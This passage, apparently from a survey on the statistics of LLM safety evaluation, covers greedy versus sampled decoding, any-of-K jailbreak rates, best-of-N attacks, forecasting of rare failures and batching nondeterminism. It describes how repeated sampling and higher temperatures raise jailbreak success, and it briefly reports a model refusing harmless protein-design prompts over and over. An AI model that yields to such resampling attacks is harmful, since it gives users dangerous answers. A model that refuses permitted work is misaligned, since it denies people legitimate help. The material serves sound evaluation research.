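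The experiment shows that a harmless greedy response does not rule out harmful sampled ones, but it does not establish that greedy decoding understates the average rate of harmful responses over a whole prompt set. It compares greedy decoding with averages over 1,024 responses to a single request per model. If the greedy response to that request is harmless, the sampled average cannot be lower. For the full set of requests, the paper plots an upper confidence limit on the probability of a toxic answer, and this limit is always above zero. Even if all 1,024 responses to a request were harmless, the 95% limit would be about 0.3%.

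### Why very high temperatures can lower measured harm

Sampling at a higher temperature may reveal more of the unsafe answers that greedy decoding misses, but only up to a point. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that raising the temperature alone made jailbreaks succeed more often, though adding random changes to the prompts as well tended to reduce the success rate. If the temperature is too high, the answers stop making sense and are rarely judged harmful.

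This can happen suddenly. Suppose that at each step only one token makes sense, and that it scores 20 points higher than each of 50,000 others. The softmax formula gives the chance of drawing the right token, and raising that to the 300th power gives the chance that a 300-token answer contains no mistakes.

| Temperature | Chance of a wrong token at each step | Chance of 300 tokens without a mistake |
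|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01% | 97% |
| 1.2 | 0.29% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 7.5% | almost 0 |
| 2.0 | 69% | almost 0 |

Each wrong token is very improbable, but there are 50,000 of them, and a higher temperature raises the probability of every one. Real models have several sensible tokens at most steps and can recover from an odd word, so the exact temperatures in the table are not a reliable guide to real models. Truncation with top-k at 64, the value in Sun and colleagues' experiment, reduces the chance of a wrong token at temperature 2 from 69% to 0.3%.

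Incoherence affects harmful answers more than refusals, because a judge can recognise a refusal from its first sentence, while useful instructions have to stay accurate for hundreds of tokens. The attack success rate can therefore fall even when the model refuses no more often. Larsen suspected this was why compliance was lowest at temperature 1 in *The Instability of Safety*.

Separate labels for refusals and failed answers help to show why a model appears safer. Wei and colleagues labeled responses "unclear" if they were off topic or showed that the model had misunderstood the prompt. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 1, GPT-4's unclear responses to the most effective jailbreak rose from 3% to 9%, while refusals rose only from 3% to 7%. More than half of the apparent gain in safety therefore came from unclear responses rather than refusals. An evaluator with only two labels, "unsafe"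 and "safe", would have counted the whole change as a gain in safety.

### Greedy decoding as a control

The usual defence of greedy decoding is practical. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that most evaluations of unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget particular information, use it because it is deterministic and reproducible. It also takes little computation, since a second response to the same prompt should be the same as the first. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) adds that greedy decoding makes it easy to determine whether a prompt can produce an unsafe answer, because there is only one response to read, whereas sampling allows far too many possible responses to check them all.

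These advantages hold when an evaluator reruns the same model on the same system. Kaya (2026) shows in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that they are less useful for comparing two models. Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on 562 harmful requests, each time supplying the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. In a repeatability check on two models, greedy decoding reproduced 100 answers exactly.

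Kaya then stored the models with 8 bits per parameter, which barely changed the probabilities they gave to ordinary text. Only 7 to 35% of the greedy answers stayed the same word for word, and the verdict changed on 3.0 to 10.1% of the prompts. The overall rates moved by 1.2 percentage points or less, which is consistent with no change. Kaya's explanation is that many of these answers were close to the boundary between refusing and complying, where a tiny change in the scores can alter an early token and turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse.

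Greedy decoding can magnify small differences between models. If 20 prompts in a set of 100 have a compliance probability of 0.52 and a change to the model lowers each to 0.48, the greedy rate drops by 20 points and the sampled rate by only 0.8. Greedy decoding can also hide large differences. If the compliance probability of 80 prompts rises from 0.02 to 0.3, the sampled rate goes up by 22.4 points and the greedy rate does not change.

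Even so, greedy decoding can detect real changes if the evaluator knows how much harmless changes affect the results. On 400 jailbreak prompts, quantizing Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits reduced the share of prompts it fulfilled from 45.0% to 34.8%, while the 8-bit version differed from the original by only 1.3 points. This difference is good evidence that the 4-bit quantization caused the drop, rather than greedy decoding's sensitivity to small changes. But the experiment measured only greedy answers, and the drop could be larger or smaller for people who sample from the same models.

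### Does a lower temperature give a more precise result?

Miller advises evaluators against lowering the temperature to narrow their error bars. An evaluation's random error comes from both the choice of prompts and the sampling of each response. Greedy decoding removes the sampling error, but it can increase the error from the choice of prompts by making expected scores differ more between prompts.

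In Miller's main example, the probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. Greedy decoding turns half of them into 0 and half into 1, which triples the variance to 1/4. In another example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, and greedy decoding raises the variance from 1/27 to 3/16 and the average from 2/3 to 3/4.

Miller compares greedy decoding with the lowest variance sampling can achieve, which takes many responses per prompt. With only one sampled response per prompt, the variance in the main example is the same as under greedy decoding. The random draws add an average of 1/6 to the variance of 1/12 between prompts, for a total of 1/4.

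The next table extends the comparison to Sets A and B. It gives the standard error in percentage points for 100 prompts, assuming they were drawn at random from a larger collection. The last column shows how far the greedy rate is from the sampled average, an error that more prompts cannot reduce.

| Compliance probabilities | Greedy | One sampled response | Many sampled responses | Bias of greedy rate |
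|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Even from 1/3 to 1 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 | +8.3 |
| Set A | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 | −5.6 |
| Set B | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 | +1.4 |

Miller's warning holds for Set A, but because of bias rather than variance. Greedy decoding gives a smaller standard error than one sampled response, so an evaluator might think the result is more precise. But the 95% confidence interval around the greedy rate would be about 0.7% to 9.3%, which excludes the sampled average of 10.6%. Adding prompts would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

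Greedy decoding can be more accurate than a single sampled run if the evaluator cares only about the 100 prompts in hand. For Set B, one sampled run would typically miss the average by 2.4 points, while greedy decoding misses it by 1.4 every time. Sampling five responses per prompt would reduce the typical error to 1.1 points. For Set A, even one sampled run is better, with a typical error of 2.3 points against 5.6 for greedy decoding. An evaluator who has only the greedy results cannot tell whether the prompts are like Set A or Set B, because every prompt is scored 0 or 1.

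### Matching the settings people use

The main argument for sampling is that a safety evaluation should predict what happens when people use the model. If a company runs its chatbot at temperature 1 and its users send requests like those in Set A, about 10.6% of the answers will be unsafe, so a greedy rate of 5% is too low a forecast. Beyer and colleagues make this argument for deployed models in general. Miller makes an exception for evaluators who want to study the model at the temperature they switch to, which would cover a product that runs at temperature zero.

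Scholten and colleagues add an argument based on the spread of a model's responses rather than their average. In their tests of unlearning, pairs of methods leaked exactly the same amount of information on a sample question under greedy decoding, but the spread of leakage over 1,024 sampled responses was very different. A developer who checked only greedy answers could not have distinguished the methods. In two other comparisons, the sampled average matched the greedy score, but individual responses still varied considerably around it.

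Evaluators often can't tell which settings to match. Fraser and colleagues list safety benchmarks that used temperatures of 0.01, 0.7 and 1.0. Anyone who downloads an open model can choose the temperature, so people who want harmful answers may not use the developer's default. Temperature is also only one part of a deployment, so an evaluator who matches it but leaves out standing instructions, such as those on Anthropic's website, could still get the forecast badly wrong.

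These difficulties are a reason to state the settings and perhaps test more than one, but they don't make greedy decoding a better forecast. When a system samples, evaluators should estimate its single-response rate from responses sampled at its own temperature and truncation settings. Greedy results are still useful for checking whether an update has changed a model's most probable answers. For closed models that reject any non-default temperature, evaluators must sample.

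## What happens when each request is tried many times?

Someone who gets a refusal can send the same request again, and a model that samples its words may comply the second time. How often at least one try succeeds depends on the number of tries and on how the probability of compliance varies from prompt to prompt, so it cannot be calculated from the single-response rate alone.

### The any-of-K and all-of-K rates

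Suppose a prompt has a compliance probability $c$ and the model responds to it $K$ times independently. Each response is safe with probability $1-c$, so all $K$ are safe with probability $(1-c)^K$. It follows that

$$\text{any-of-}K = 1-(1-c)^K, \qquad \text{all-of-}K = c^K$$

At $c = 0.01$, a single response is unsafe 1% of the time, but 100 responses include at least one unsafe response 63% of the time, and 300 do so 95% of the time. The chance that all 100 are unsafe is practically zero.

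The all-of-K rate comes from work on agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *τ-bench* because a customer-service agent has to follow the rules every time. In their tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had offered the same 61% chance of success on each attempt, the agent would have completed only about 2% ($0.61^8$) in all eight. It must therefore have completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

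Both formulas assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states explicitly. This assumption holds if each attempt starts a new conversation with the same text and new random draws, but fails if the model can see its earlier refusals or if the person rewords the request after each one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that near-identical repeats, independently varied prompts and adaptive attacks produce different success curves.

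### Two models with the same single-response rate

The any-of-K rate for a whole prompt set is the average of its prompts' any-of-K probabilities. Two invented models, X and Y, both have a single-response rate of 5%. Model X has a compliance probability of 0.05 on every prompt, while Model Y always complies with 5% of the prompts and never with the rest.

| Responses per prompt | Model X, any-of-K | Model Y, any-of-K | Model X, all-of-K | Model Y, all-of-K |
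|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | almost 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | almost 0 | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% | almost 0 | 5% |

A persistent person could get nearly anything from Model X, while Model Y's developer has a short list of prompts to fix.

For a given single-response rate, the any-of-K rate is highest when every prompt has the same compliance probability. Putting the overall rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit, and real prompt sets usually fall well below it. Sets A and B from the discussion of greedy decoding had single-response rates of 10.6% and 13.6%. For 50 responses, the formula gives more than 99% for both sets, but the correct figure is about 71% for each. The 20 riskier prompts in each set almost certainly get an unsafe answer within 50 tries, while the other 80, each with a compliance probability of 0.02, get one 64% of the time.

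The rate also climbs more slowly with each try, because the prompts that most easily produce unsafe answers do so early, leaving the more resistant ones. If compliance probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of prompts with no unsafe answer after $K$ tries is $1/(K+1)$, which is 10% after 9 tries and 1% after 99. If every prompt had a compliance probability of 0.5, only 0.2% would remain after 9 tries.

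Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that this slowdown depends on the prompts whose probability of an unsafe response is close to zero. On any single prompt, the chance of seeing only safe responses shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. Across a prompt set, the shortfall from 100% can shrink more slowly, as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in tries divides it by the same factor. This happens when the number of prompts near zero itself follows a power law. The explanation fits data from jailbreak tests of several models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose rate rose faster than a power law. It had produced an unsafe answer to every request within the allowed number of tries, so no group of resistant requests slowed the rise.

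*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, found that the share of test scenarios with at least one failure rose for every model as testers added runs. Each run is another chance to fail, so the speed of the rise is more informative than the rise itself. Many of the vulnerable scenarios failed within the first few runs, and a smaller group failed only after more.

### Estimating the rate from a limited number of responses

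Evaluators have to estimate these rates from the responses they collect. Suppose $n$ responses to a prompt include $u$ unsafe ones. The obvious method is to estimate the compliance probability as $u/n$ and put it into the formula. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives biased results. They were measuring how often at least one of $K$ computer programs written by a model works, which is the same calculation, and they used an unbiased estimator:

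$$\widehat{\text{any-of-}K} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-u}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}, \qquad K \le n$$

The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts the possible groups of $K$ responses from the $n$, and the one in the numerator counts the groups with no unsafe response. The estimate is therefore the share of groups that contain at least one unsafe response. With 10 responses, 2 of them unsafe, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five are entirely safe. The estimate for the any-of-5 rate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78, while the obvious method gives $1 - 0.8^5$, or 0.67.

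If the true compliance probability is 0.2, the correct value is 0.67. The obvious method gives this value when exactly two responses are unsafe, but the count varies. With no unsafe responses, the estimate drops by 0.67 to zero, while with four it rises by only 0.25. As a result, the obvious method gives 0.59 on average, whereas the unbiased estimator gives 0.67. The unbiased estimate can still be far off for any one prompt, so evaluators average it over the whole set of prompts.

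Yao and colleagues give the matching estimator for the all-of-K rate, $\binom{u}{K}/\binom{n}{K}$. In the example it is zero, because only two responses are unsafe and so no group of five can be entirely unsafe.

Neither estimator works when $K$ is larger than $n$. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the any-of-1,000 rate from 100 responses per prompt. The obvious method does badly because it treats a prompt with no unsafe answers in 100 tries as perfectly safe. A prompt with a compliance probability of 0.002 would produce no unsafe answers in 100 tries 82% of the time, but at least one in 1,000 tries 86% of the time.

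Feng and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the compliance probabilities of the whole set. If $A_n$ is the observed any-of-$n$ rate, their forecast is

$$A_K \approx 1 - (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The fitted number $\alpha$ describes how the probabilities are distributed near zero. A small $\alpha$ means many prompts are highly resistant, so the rate will rise slowly. If 60% of prompts have had an unsafe answer after 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.1^{0.4}$, or 84%.

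They tested the forecast on 12 combinations of jailbreak method, model and judge, using 159 HarmBench requests. It differed from the measured rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. The obvious method's estimate was too low in every combination except one where the rate was already 100%. The fit applies only to the combination it came from, so a different prompt set or judge would need a new fit.

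### How the best of 392 responses changed a conclusion

Huang and colleagues based their claim about decoding settings on one response selected from many. For each request, they generated eight responses from Llama 2 13B Chat under each of 49 settings, 392 in total. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and a judge checked it. The researchers reported an attack success rate of 89%, against 31% for an established jailbreak method.

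The 31%, however, came from one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a prompt that draws an unsafe answer only 1% of the time would draw at least one in 392 tries 98% of the time. The two percentages therefore cannot show which method is more effective. Huang and colleagues could have run a fairer test by trying 392 of the 500 candidate prompts that the established method already generates for each request.

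Chouldechova and colleagues' rerun sampled 49 responses per request under each setting. The single-response rate mostly stayed near 20%, but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature and as the top-k and top-p settings allowed more tokens. For the smaller 7B model, the single-response rate climbed more noticeably with temperature, so the settings had some effect there even without repeated sampling.

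The any-of-49 rate can rise while the single-response rate stays the same, because a higher temperature changes how compliance probabilities are spread across prompts. Suppose that at a low temperature a model always complies with 20 of 100 prompts and never with the other 80. Both rates are then 20%. At a higher temperature, the probability of compliance falls to 0.8 for each of the 20 prompts and rises to 0.05 for each of the 80. The single-response rate is still 20%, from 16 unsafe answers in the first group and 4 in the second. But the any-of-49 rate is now 94%, because each of the 80 prompts has a 92% chance of at least one unsafe answer.

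Chen and colleagues had seen the same pattern in programming, where variety is useful. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100. An evaluator who picks the temperature with the highest single-response rate may therefore be using the wrong one to test a model against persistent attackers.

Repeating a plain request can also work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, though under a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports an any-of-K rate for a new jailbreak should show that it beats plain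 repetition.

The 83% probably overstates the danger. Some of the requests were mild, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Judging errors also accumulate, because one mistaken verdict among 50 is enough for a request to count as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a judge that searched for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as answered after 100 tries, but an informal reading of the responses found that about 42% were.

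Results from a stricter judge suggest that very high temperatures don't help attackers much. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent plain harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B up to 1,000 times. The share of requests that got at least one harmful response in 1,000 tries peaked near temperature 1 and fell sharply above it as the responses became incoherent.

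### When two models swap places

Beyer and colleagues also compared models under attack, using one jailbreak method on 100 HarmBench requests at temperature 0.7. The ranking of two models depended on the number of responses sampled per request.

| Model | Attack success rate, 1 response | Attack success rate, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |

Beyer and colleagues attribute the reversal to Gemma's greater tendency to produce rare but severely harmful responses. The percentages support this. For prompts that got at least one unsafe answer, the average probability of compliance is roughly the single-response rate divided by the any-of-50 rate. This is 0.23 for Gemma and 0.47 for Llama, so Gemma gave unsafe answers to more prompts but, on average, less often to each.

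With only 100 prompts, the 8-point gap at 50 responses has a standard error of about 5 points and could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the loss of Gemma's 17-point advantage. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini, where the method with the lower single-response rate had the higher rate at 15 tries.

### From a small test to millions of requests

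A deployed model also receives far more requests than any evaluator can test, and most of them differ from one another. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one, but a service that handles a billion would have about 100 on average.

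Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures from a small test in which none may occur. If a model answers $N$ different queries once each, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-c_i)$$

They call this the aggregate risk. When all the queries have the same compliance probability, it reduces to the any-of-K formula. In practice, a few queries with unusually high probabilities often account for much of the risk, and a small test is likely to miss them. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate what the highest probability will be among $N$ queries.

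They begin by converting each test query's compliance probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln c)$, which keeps the queries in the same order. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, its logarithm should fall along a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

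The slope $a$ is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of $N$ queries should score at about the level that one query in $N$ exceeds, so they set $S$ to $1/N$ and solve for the score, then convert it back into a probability:

$$\psi_N = -\frac{\ln N + b}{a}, \qquad c_N = e^{-e^{-\psi_N}}$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before $b$ in the last step, which does not follow from the line before it.)

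For example, suppose one test query in 100 has a compliance probability above 0.001, or $10^{-3}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01, or $10^{-2}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. The method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Highest compliance probability |
|---|---|
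| 100 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.13 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.26 (forecast) |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each might see no unsafe answers, while the forecast would be that a query among the next million produces an unsafe answer about a quarter of the time.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on much larger sets. In most tests they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, directly from the token probabilities instead of sampling responses, which would have taken much more computation. The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

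| What they forecast | Average error, top-ten method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low, and the average of 1.7 means a factor of 50. The errors varied widely. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team predicted 90,000 queries from 900. For the average error to be 1.7, the 28% of forecasts outside that range must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method is good enough to flag many risks before release, but a developer could not safely rely on a single forecast.

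Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look ready for release when it isn't. The top-ten method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, against 72% for the log-normal method. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled at least 100 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for key words. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, and the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

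The forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the queries the model will receive later. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, and their larger query sets were at most 1,000 times the size of their test sets, far short of billions of queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer, 2026) shows that the forecast can be far too low when the test lacks a rare kind of input that users will send. For all eleven models tested, the forecast underestimated the probability that a response to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The method may have done worse on these prompts because real users' prompts are more varied than queries written by a single model. Schwarzer proposes training the model itself so that its rare failures are easier to forecast.

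*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several other approaches to rare behaviour, some of which estimate the probability of harm for one fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does this by importance sampling. The method adjusts the model's internal activity to create a similar but less safe version, samples from that version, and corrects for the change:

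$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ is unsafe}]\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of response $y_i$ under the original model and $q$ is its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain unsafe answer 1,000 times as often, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an answer. The method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. At that rate, 500 responses from the original model would contain no unsafe answer 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it will miss any kind of harmful answer that the altered model never produces.

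### Which rate fits which safety question

| Safety question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many harmful requests get an unsafe answer if people ask once? | Single-response rate |
| How many can someone get answered by trying up to K times? | Any-of-K rate |
| How many does a jailbreak unlock every time? | All-of-K rate |
| How many does the model handle safely all K times? | 100% minus the any-of-K rate |
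| Will any of N different requests get an unsafe answer? | Aggregate risk |

The any-of-$K$ rate suits harms for which one unsafe answer is enough, provided that people could realistically make $K$ tries and can recognise the answer they want. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about programs. Picking the best of $K$ requires tests that show which one works, and a user without such tests needs a single good answer. People can easily tell whether an abusive message is what they wanted, but someone who wants dangerous technical instructions may get 50 responses, one of them accurate, and be unable to tell which. For that person the any-of-50 rate overstates the risk, and the single-response rate may be closer to it.

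Over-refusal needs a different measure, because a user who gets one mistaken refusal can ask again. The share of harmless requests that a model refuses all $K$ times shows how often asking again would fail. In Weidener and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same harmless protein-design prompts nearly every time, so asking again would hardly have helped.

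## Why do results change at temperature zero, and what does a fixed seed fix?

A model often gives different responses to the same prompt under greedy decoding, even though greedy decoding uses no random numbers. This happens because the model's scores vary slightly between runs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can change with the number of requests a server is handling. A fixed seed doesn't prevent this, since it controls only the random draws.

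### How rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post by an AI company, gives the example of a machine that keeps three digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which the machine stores as 1,250.

When a computer adds three or more numbers, the stored result can depend on which two it adds first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this for bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run. The next number after 1 that bfloat16 can store is about 1.0078, so it rounds anything in between to one of those two values.

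| Order of addition | First sum, as stored | Second sum, exact | Second sum, as stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0043 | 1.0078 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1 | 1.0027 | 1 |

In the first row, the two small numbers together are just large enough to round the result up. In the second row, each small number disappears when the machine adds it to 1. With 32 bits per number, both orders give the same result in this example. A language model computes each token's score through many layers of sums, often with thousands of terms, so a different order of addition can easily change the final scores slightly.

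### Why a busy server adds in a different order

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch to keep the many cores of its graphics processors (GPUs) busy. When the batch is large, each core can calculate whole sums by itself, but a small batch has fewer sums than cores, so the software may split each sum between cores and then add the partial results. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab identifies this as the main reason that hosted models give varying responses at temperature zero. The variation looks random to users because they can't see how busy the server is.

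Some GPU operations add results from parallel cores as they arrive, in an unpredictable order, but the calculation of a model's next-token scores typically uses none of these operations. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The company disputes the more common account, which blames parallel hardware alone, and quotes a passage in which Yuan and colleagues describe the problem in roughly those terms. It adds that servers running on ordinary processors would have the same problem with batches.

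Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) provide further evidence for this correction in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They ran each text through a model twice alone and then once in a batch. The two solo runs always agreed on the most probable token, but the batched run sometimes differed from them.

They also found that the effect can disappear at some input lengths. For one small Qwen model, batching changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps when the input was 256 tokens long, but at none when it was 512. A developer who tested only the longer inputs would wrongly conclude that the system always gives the same output for the same input.

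### From a near-tie to a different response

A tiny change in the scores matters only when the top two are almost equal. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model answered the same question on two different setups. On one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word.

In 32,640 steps of a small Qwen model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the top token 62 times (0.19%). Each time, the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, a gap such as that between probabilities of 40% and 38%. Only 4.3% of all steps were such near-ties.

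But a response has many tokens. If changes were independent, a rate of 0.19% per token would give a 300-token response a 43% chance of containing at least one change. After the first change, the two versions continue from different text and may never match again.

Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It asked the model 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, with 1,000 tokens per response. The model gave 80 distinct responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

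The company then replaced the model's arithmetic routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 responses were then identical.

### What exact repetition costs

Keeping the order fixed rules out some of the shortcuts that make servers fast. In a speed test with a smaller model, the company's first deterministic version took 55 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26, and an improved version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. This version took 34% longer than normal on average.

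Other fixes reduce the rounding or the number of near-ties. Yuan and colleagues compared 16-bit with 32-bit arithmetic by running a reasoning model on 500 maths problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to keep its top two scores further apart.

| Fix | Variation before | Variation after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant routines, Thinking Machines Lab | 80 distinct responses in 1,000 | 1 | 62 to 112% more time |
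| Batch-invariant routines, LMSYS | Up to 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials | 1 | 34% more time on average |
| 32-bit arithmetic, Yuan and colleagues | Over 90% of problems had differing responses | 2.2% | About twice the time and memory |
| Training for wider gaps, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | 53.8% of responses changed with batching | 38.1% | 1.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy |

The first two fixes make responses repeat exactly, but only on one setup. A different type of GPU may produce a different response, which it will then repeat exactly. Higher precision gives less exact repetition but helps across machines, so it suits a team that wants to reproduce another team's greedy results on its own hardware.

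The effect on scores can be large when a test is short and the responses are long. With bfloat16 arithmetic and greedy decoding, the same reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups, or between two and three problems. Yuan and colleagues found less variation in models that answer without long reasoning.

### How often the verdict changes too

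A change in wording affects a safety evaluation only if it changes the verdict, and most changes don't. In the greedy reruns by Zhang and colleagues, only 12 to 58% of responses stayed exactly the same, depending on the model and prompts, but just 1.0 to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed.

*The Instability of Safety* shows a similar gap between how often the text changes and how often the verdict does. Larsen's five greedy responses were not all identical for 26.6% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 82.4% with Qwen 2.5 7B, but the verdict varied on only about 5% of prompts with Llama and about 9% with Qwen.

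The difference between wording and verdicts makes sense if the first few tokens usually determine whether a model refuses or complies. A near-tie at token 103 would usually come too late to change the verdict. Reasoning models could be more sensitive, because they may write thousands of tokens before the answer, and a change anywhere in that reasoning could change the verdict. Neither experiment tested this.

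Neither experiment established that batching caused the changes. Zhang and colleagues say it did, but they used batches of eight throughout, so the number of requests per batch can't be the whole explanation. The mix of requests in each batch could have changed the order in which numbers were added, because text length also affects how the software divides the work. Larsen names GPU arithmetic as the likely cause but did not turn on the settings that would have tested this.

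### A paired test of batching and refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested batching directly in four linked studies. The basic design sends the same prompt to the same model under greedy decoding, alone and in batches of up to 32, and checks whether the verdict changes. The safety half of the test consists of harmful requests, jailbreak prompts and questions designed to expose bias. The other half consists of ordinary questions about knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, without which an evaluator could mistake a general instability for a weakness in safety training.

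The first study covered three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Safety verdicts changed in 0.51% of comparisons and verdicts on ordinary questions in 0.14%, which suggested that batching affected safety more. But a reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the automatic scorer failed to recognise. Kadadekar's corrected rate is about 0.16%, or one or two verdicts on a prompt set the size of Larsen's. That rate is close to the uncorrected rate for ordinary questions, so scoring errors may account for most of the apparent difference.

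The second study extended the test to 15 models and found no general tendency for safety verdicts to change more than other verdicts. The rate at which safety verdicts changed ranged from 0 to 2.39% across models. Models whose wording changed more under batching also tended to have more verdict changes (a correlation of 0.91), while the type of safety training made no detectable difference. An evaluator can therefore screen a model for verdict changes by checking how often its wording changes, without judging any responses.

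The third study tested whether results depend on which other requests are in the batch. It found no overall effect, but the smallest effect it could reliably detect was 4.7 percentage points. That is about twice the highest rate of change for any model in the second study, so the test would have missed an effect of the size the other studies suggest. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together.

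These two studies disagree about the direction of the changes:

| Study | From refusal to compliance, or safe to unsafe | From compliance to refusal, or unsafe to safe |
|---|---|---|
| 15 models, different batch sizes | 81 | 159 |
| Different neighbours in the batch | 28 | 3 |

Both imbalances are larger than chance would normally produce if every change were independent. But the first study tried each prompt at several batch sizes, so one borderline prompt could contribute several changes in the same direction, and the second study has only 31 changes. The table supports, at most, the conclusion that batching does not consistently make models safer or less safe.

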